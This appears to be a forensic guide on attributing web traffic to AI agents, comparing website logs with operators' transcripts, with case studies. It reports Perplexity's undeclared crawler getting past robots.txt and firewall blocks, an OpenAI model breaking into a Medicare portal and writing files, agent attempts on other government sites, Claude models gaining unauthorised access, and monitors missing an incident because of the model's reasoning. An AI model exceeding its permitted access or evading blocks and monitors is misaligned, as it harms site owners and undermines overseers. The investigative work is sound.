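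A search of GitHub led to a better explanation, that ARWP stands for Agent-Ready Web Profile, an open-source project by Dennis Kharlanau. Its code contains the same user-agent string, and hrbrmstr confirmed from the code that the scanner follows a fixed checklist. Another program could copy the name and the checklist, but there is no obvious reason to write one, so the two together are strong evidence of which software made the requests.

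All eight addresses fell within the ranges that GitHub publishes for Actions, a service that runs users' programs on temporary machines called runners. This is strong evidence that the scans ran on GitHub's service. The addresses also belonged to Microsoft's network, but that proves little because anyone can rent a machine there.

Counting by address would give eight visitors with seven requests each. hrbrmstr instead inferred one batch job spread over several machines, because requests from different regions arrived within milliseconds of each other. That is the most likely explanation, though separate jobs that started together could produce the same timing.

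The log doesn't identify the person who started the scan. Kharlanau wrote the software, but the code is public and other people can run it on GitHub. GitHub's records of the runners would be the obvious place to look for the account, but hrbrmstr didn't have them.

### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

A dispute between Cloudflare and Perplexity in August 2025 raised the same problem on a much larger scale. Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity could still read their pages after they blocked its two declared bots, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe Cloudflare's investigation in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*.

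Cloudflare bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and no public links led to. It put up a robots.txt file that barred all bots and added firewall rules against Perplexity's declared bots. It then asked Perplexity questions about the domains and received detailed information about their content.

When the firewall blocked Perplexity's declared bot, Cloudflare recorded further requests with the user-agent string of Chrome on a Mac. They came from several networks and from addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges. When Cloudflare blocked these requests as well, Perplexity's answers became less specific and lacked details from the pages.

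Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT as a comparison. ChatGPT-User fetched robots.txt and stopped when the file barred it. When Cloudflare removed the rule and returned a block page, ChatGPT-User stopped again, and Cloudflare recorded no further attempts under other names.

In the post, Cloudflare also reported 20 to 25 million declared Perplexity-User requests a day across its network, and 3 to 6 million undeclared ones. It said it had recognised the undeclared crawler across tens of thousands of domains by a fingerprint based on machine learning and network signals. It removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added the fingerprint to a blocking rule available to all customers.

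### Perplexity's reply

In Perplexity's first response, spokesperson Jesse Dwyer called the post a sales pitch and said its screenshots "show that no content was accessed", according to Dataconomy (2025).

Perplexity then gave a more specific explanation in a post on X, quoted in TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*. It said Cloudflare had apparently mistaken 3 to 6 million daily requests of unrelated Browserbase traffic for Perplexity's. Perplexity said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through Browserbase, for "highly specialized tasks". Its other explanation, also quoted by PC Gamer, was that Cloudflare wanted publicity.

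Perplexity also argued that its assistant fetches pages when a user asks a question, while a traditional crawler collects pages in advance. This difference is relevant to which rules should apply to the requests, but it doesn't show who sent them.

### The test and the totals

The test is good evidence that some system working for Perplexity fetched the pages. The domains were new and unindexed, so Perplexity could hardly have got their content from a search engine or an old copy. The answers also lost detail when Cloudflare blocked the undeclared requests, which links those requests to the answers. Without that link, a single Chrome-like request might have come from one of the unrelated scanners that visit new domains. The comparison with ChatGPT also makes it less likely that the set-up itself produced the second visitor.

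This result would still hold if Browserbase was involved, because Perplexity acknowledged using the service, and a browser that Perplexity rents and directs fetches pages for Perplexity. Dwyer's statement that no content was accessed is hard to reconcile with the detailed answers Cloudflare described. Cloudflare could have strengthened the test by giving each visitor a different version of the page, as Seiden and colleagues later did, and by publishing the log lines with their times and addresses.

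The totals also depend on an assumption Cloudflare had to make to count requests on other sites, that any visitor with the same fingerprint was working for Perplexity. If the fingerprint described Browserbase's standard browser, it would also match Browserbase's other customers. By Perplexity's figures, Perplexity would then account for at most 1.5% of the disputed traffic (45,000 ÷ 3 million), and the new blocking rule would mostly affect other companies.

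Neither Cloudflare nor Perplexity published enough to establish how much of the disputed traffic was Perplexity's. Cloudflare did not list the traits in its fingerprint or say how often it matched someone else's browser. Perplexity's figure of 45,000 requests is self-reported and covers one supplier, so even if correct it doesn't rule out undeclared requests from other networks. Browserbase's post names Perplexity as an agent provider but gives no request counts. Comparing Browserbase's session records for one day with the requests that Cloudflare's fingerprint matched could show how much of the traffic came from Perplexity and how much from other customers.

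Lee announced Browserbase as one of the signed agents just over three weeks after the accusation. Its signatures could have distinguished its traffic from that of other Chrome-like visitors, which would have tested part of Perplexity's explanation. But if Browserbase's customers shared a key, the signatures would not have distinguished Perplexity's traffic from that of the other customers.

### Later evidence

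Reddit ran a similar test before suing Perplexity in October 2025. It created a post that only Google's search engine could crawl, and Reddit says Perplexity's answers included the post's contents within hours. Reddit infers that Perplexity or one of three scraping companies copied the contents from Google's results. If so, Reddit's log would contain Google's visit and none from Perplexity. Copying from search results can't explain Cloudflare's result, because no search engine had indexed the test domains.

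Reddit also subpoenaed records from Google that neither Reddit nor Cloudflare could have obtained from its own logs. According to these records, the three scrapers made about 3.1 billion automated views of results pages containing Reddit content between 1 and 13 July 2025. The scrapers sell to many customers, so the total doesn't show how many of those views were for Perplexity.

Perplexity asked the court to dismiss the case. It objected to the "daisy chain" of steps between itself and the alleged scraping, and argued that merely buying scraped data does not make it liable, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims* (2026). Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the court largely refused to dismiss the claims against SerpApi and Perplexity. A court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true at that stage, so the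 ruling doesn't confirm them.

In a lawsuit filed in December 2025, The New York Times (2025) counts more than 175,000 attempts by Perplexity to reach its website in August 2025, after it had blocked both of Perplexity's declared bots. The site may have refused some or all of these attempts, and the newspaper doesn't explain in the complaint how it attributed them to Perplexity. For undeclared visits, it relies partly on Cloudflare's post, whose writers it calls "four independent investigators". They were writing for Cloudflare about Cloudflare's own tests, so the complaint doesn't independently confirm the totals.

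The complaint also cites reports from June 2024 that don't depend on Cloudflare. The developer Robb Knight found that Perplexity had apparently got past his firewall, and WIRED reported that an undisclosed address linked to Perplexity had probably visited its publisher's sites thousands of times. These reports make undeclared access by Perplexity more plausible, but thousands of visits to one publisher's sites aren't enough to show that such access amounted to millions of requests a day across Cloudflare's network.

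## Comparing the website's records with the agent operator's

The argument over Perplexity's traffic remains open partly because neither side published records that outsiders could compare. When an agent operator shares its records, outsiders can learn things that a website's logs can't show, such as which run sent a request. The operator usually keeps a transcript of each run, which lists the model's tool calls (instructions to the software that acts for it, such as "open this address"), their results and often the model's reasoning.

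### Matching the two records

Suppose OpenAI gives the kettle shop the transcript of one run, and the shop wants to know whether that run produced the entries in its CDN log. The comparison takes four steps.

1. Align the clocks. Convert both records to UTC, then find a few requests that both sides can identify beyond doubt, such as a signed request whose nonce both sides logged. The difference between the two recorded times gives the correction for the rest of the run. Ask the operator what its times mean, because a model may issue a tool call several seconds before the browser sends a request.
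2. List the run's tool calls, including clicks and form submissions. A transcript may record a click only as a position on the screen, so the investigator may have to work out which link was there.
3. Match each call to a log line by exact address, time and response size. The address includes anything after the question mark. The sizes may differ even for a true match, because a transcript may hold just the text that the software extracted from the page.
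4. Explain every leftover entry on either side.

In this invented example, the investigator has already corrected the operator's times.

| Operator's transcript | Shop's CDN log | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 14:22:07, open /kettles/model-a | 14:22:07, GET, 200, usual size | A match |
| 14:22:31, open /kettles/model-b | 14:22:31, GET, 301; 14:22:32, GET /kettles/model-b2, 200 | The shop redirected the browser to a new address |
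| 14:23:05, open /delivery, success | No line | The browser used its stored copy |
| 14:23:40, open /reviews, success after ten seconds | 14:23:40, GET, 503; 14:23:49, GET, 200 | The software tried again after a server error |
| No entry | 14:24:30, GET /account/orders, 200 | Another client, or a gap in the transcript |

The missing log line for the delivery page has several possible explanations besides a stored copy. The CDN may have lost the entry, or the operator's software may have taken the text from a search index. The transcript could also be false. To choose between these explanations, the investigator can check whether the shop allows browsers to store that page and whether the transcript contains wording that the shop published only that day. If the transcript contains that wording, the agent must have got the text from a recent copy somehow.

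The model's final answer is separate evidence from the tool calls. If the answer mentions the delivery terms but the transcript has no call to open them, the model may have made them up, and one would expect no request for them in the website's log.

The request for the customer's orders is the most serious unmatched entry. With a local agent, the user may have clicked the link while the agent was working. With a cloud agent, the investigator should ask the operator whether a second program worked on the same task and whether the transcript is complete. Until someone answers, the shop can't attribute that request to the agent's run.

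### The chance of a coincidence

A match on time alone is poor evidence when many agents share the same addresses. Suppose a provider's address pool sends the shop 600 requests an hour that have nothing to do with the run. The investigator accepts any log line within two seconds of the transcript's time, before or after, so the window is four seconds long. On average it contains 600 ÷ 3,600 × 4 = 0.67 unrelated requests. If these arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance that at least one falls in the window is

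1 − e^(−0.67) = 0.49, or about 49%.

A tool call that never reached the shop would therefore appear to match an entry in the shop's log about half the time. A window of half a second either way would reduce this to about 15%, but many access logs record only whole seconds.

Requiring the exact page helps much more. If kettle A's page gets six of the 600 unrelated requests, the window contains an average of 6 ÷ 3,600 × 4 = 0.0067 such requests, and the chance of a coincidental match falls to about 0.7%. This is the chance of finding a match if the run never contacted the shop. The chance that a particular match is wrong also depends on how reliable the transcript is.

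Multiplying 0.7% by 0.7% gives the chance of false matches for both kettles A and B, about 1 in 20,000, only if a false match on one page makes a false match on the other no more likely. But another customer's agent comparing the same two kettles would open both pages at a similar pace. If half of the unrelated visitors who produce a false match for kettle A also produce one for kettle B, the chance of both is about 0.35%, or 1 in 290. Page components are an extreme case. A browser that opens one page may request forty pictures and scripts, so forty matching lines are little stronger evidence than one.

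An investigator can also produce a false match by trying many possibilities. Suppose nobody knows the clock error, and the investigator tries 50 corrections spaced four seconds apart. The chance that at least one falsely matches kettle A's page is about 28%. The investigator should therefore work out the correction from other requests, before anyone looks at the disputed one. The same problem arises when an operator searches thousands of transcripts for one that fits.

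A random value that both sides recorded, such as a nonce or a code in a link, avoids most of this arithmetic.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model gained access to non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures from Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), OpenAI was testing the model internally and had asked it to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria.

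Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released in November. Services Australia is the agency responsible for Medicare.

| Australian eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5am | The model enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tip-offs from the public |
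| 11 September, 2.12pm | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms that the portal has a vulnerability |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the access to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Both dates can be right, because 4am on 19 June in eastern Australia was 6pm on 18 June in UTC. The common figure of 84 days between access and notice mixes time zones, because it counts from 18 June (UTC) to 10 September (Australian time). Using Australian dates for both events gives 83 days.

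A site that kept its logs for 30 days would have deleted the lines from 18 June on 18 July, 54 days before OpenAI's notice. It would have lost them even if OpenAI had sent the notice as soon as it found the incident. A site that kept its logs for 60 days would still have had the lines on 12 August, when OpenAI found the incident, but not on 10 September, when it sent the notice. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

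Some of the later delay came from the government. OpenAI's email offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but Services Australia did not contact the company for details until 22 September, eleven days after its staff found the email.

### Were files written to the server?

OpenAI's description of the incident changed during September. In its email of 10 September, quoted by Information Age, it said the model had created and read back "a small test file on the server". OpenAI also said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys.

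Two weeks later, the public accounts seemed to conflict. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reported that OpenAI said the model had accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names. Albanese said the model had also written files to an internal server, which OpenAI did not mention in its published account.

The next day, Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, pointed out that the portal had for years created temporary chart images whenever someone requested a chart. This might be a harmless explanation for some of the written files, but it doesn't fit the test file in OpenAI's email.

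On 28 September OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The passages that Gibson reprints say that the model retrieved internal files and credentials and "wrote files", so OpenAI and the government agree that it wrote files. OpenAI had earlier found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. That first reading was evidently unreliable, even though OpenAI had the complete transcripts throughout. An investigator should save each version of an operator's account with its date.

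The portal's logs could be used to check independently, for example, how many files the model wrote. But Martin reported on 25 September that neither side had released logs of the agent's activity. The government's claim about files was under forensic investigation at the time, according to Novaknown. Services Australia's test on 15 September established that someone could have entered the portal this way, but it was not log evidence of the June visit. The public account of that visit therefore comes mainly from what OpenAI has said about its own records.

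OpenAI has said its review found no evidence of access to anyone's medical records, but the list of affected websites has grown. OpenAI named four Australian government sites in its September statement and later gave notice of a sixth, according to *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). In November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator and a duty on AI companies to report hacks, according to *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026). A short deadline for such reports would give websites a better chance of saving their logs.

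### Attempts that outsiders found

News reports of further attempts on other websites are based on work by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) draws on the public records of urlquery.net, a security service that scans web addresses people submit. The records include tens of thousands of scans that AI agents apparently requested. Some were attempts to break into three providers of public data: the University of New Mexico's digital library on 25 and 26 May, the statistics site Data USA on 28 May, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW) on 20 and 21 June.

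The researchers found no sign that any of the three attempts succeeded. They could not rule out success, because urlquery also runs private scans and the agents may have used other routes.

The attempts on AIHW and Data USA were linked to OpenAI because their targets, tactics and timing resembled earlier activity that OpenAI had confirmed came from its agents. This evidence is circumstantial, since another company's agents could in principle have looked for the same statistics in the same week. OpenAI's response made the link much stronger. A spokesperson told Martin that much of the activity overlapped with cases the company was already investigating, and OpenAI's statement of 28 September describes unsuccessful attempts to get past AIHW's access controls.

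The dates suggest more than one attempt on AIHW. In Information Age's timeline, the model failed to get non-public data from AIHW shortly before it entered the Medicare portal on 19 June. The scans that Cable and colleagues found came a day or two later, so they were probably a separate event. Matching the two accounts by website alone would treat both events as one.

AIHW's own log might not have identified OpenAI. When a scanning service opens a page, the website normally receives the service's IP address, and looking up that address would identify the service. The service's records may then be better evidence than the website's.

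A week later, the Transluce researchers extended the search to Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes failed attempts on a US Department of Education website and on Library and Archives Canada. The researchers found no case in these records of agents obtaining information that wasn't already public.

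Investigators at Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, were more cautious about what the agents might have obtained. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours examining public data and reported in *Rogue Agents Investigation* that they could not rule out access to sensitive data, because some records had disappeared or were inaccessible. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, reported that the investigators identified 55 websites targeted between March and 20 September, and that most of the data the agents collected was public.

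### Anthropic's searches of its own transcripts

Anthropic's first search of its transcripts missed an incident. In July 2026 it searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The tests should have been offline, but a configuration mistake had left some connected. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

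The company had used an AI agent to help find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It contained a fourth incident, from January. A website that keeps logs for 30 days would have deleted its record of that visit by early March.

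Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity", so there may have been milder cases.

Finding the four known incidents again is a useful but weak check on a search. If the search missed 30% of such incidents, and its misses were independent, it would still find all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems. That review could also have missed incidents, so anyone relying on it should ask which transcripts the company searched and how it selected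 them. A website can make such a search easier by supplying exact addresses and times.

The model's reasoning can mislead people who read a transcript. Anthropic first reported that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated, but later concluded that it should not have based such strong claims on Claude's own statements. In a test of several monitoring programs, those that read the model's reasoning would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because the reasoning described the environment as simulated. Tool calls and their responses are better for matching against the website's logs, which can hold an independent record of the same exchange.

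### Wording a finding

A finding should be limited to what the available records support. The table starts with the weakest claim about identity and ends with a claim about a particular run.

| Wording | Records needed |
|---|---|
| A client naming itself ChatGPT-User requested this page | A log line with the address, time and user-agent string |
| The request very probably came from OpenAI's systems | The visitor's real IP address, and OpenAI's list from that date |
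| Someone holding a key published at chatgpt.com signed a request for this page | The signature headers, the covered parts of the request (including the method and full address) and the public key from that date |
| The site sent this page in full to that client | The CDN's status, byte count and completion field, and the page's normal size |
| This run requested the page | The operator's transcript, matched to the log line, with the leftovers explained |
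| This run received the page | All the records for the delivery and the run's request, and the response in the operator's transcript |

A claim that the model read the page would also require the operator's record of what its software passed to the model.

Identity and delivery have separate rows because a shop can prove that it sent the whole page without knowing who received it, or verify the signature on a request that it refused. The wording should also name the source of each fact. "OpenAI says its model wrote files to the portal's server" is accurate for the Medicare case, but "the portal's logs show that the model wrote files" would need logs that neither side had released at the time of Martin's report.

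Cable and colleagues grade their claims in a similar way. They link "at least some" of the activity to OpenAI's agents and mark the events on their timeline as higher or moderate confidence. They consider their November 2025 evidence weaker because those requests were less sophisticated and might have come from different agents.

Negative findings need the same care. The shop can support the statement "The CDN log for 14:00 to 15:00 UTC contains no request for the returns page from this session", provided it also states whether the log is complete and whether browsers may store the page. Its logs can't support the broader statement "The agent did not open the returns page", which covers everything the agent did.

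For the kettle shop, a finding based on good records from both sides might read: "At 14:22:07 UTC on 3 December 2026, the shop's CDN sent the complete page for kettle A in response to a request signed with a key published at chatgpt.com. OpenAI's transcript of the run contains a request for the same page with the same nonce, and a response containing the page's text." If OpenAI declined to share the transcript, the shop would have to delete the second sentence but could keep the first.
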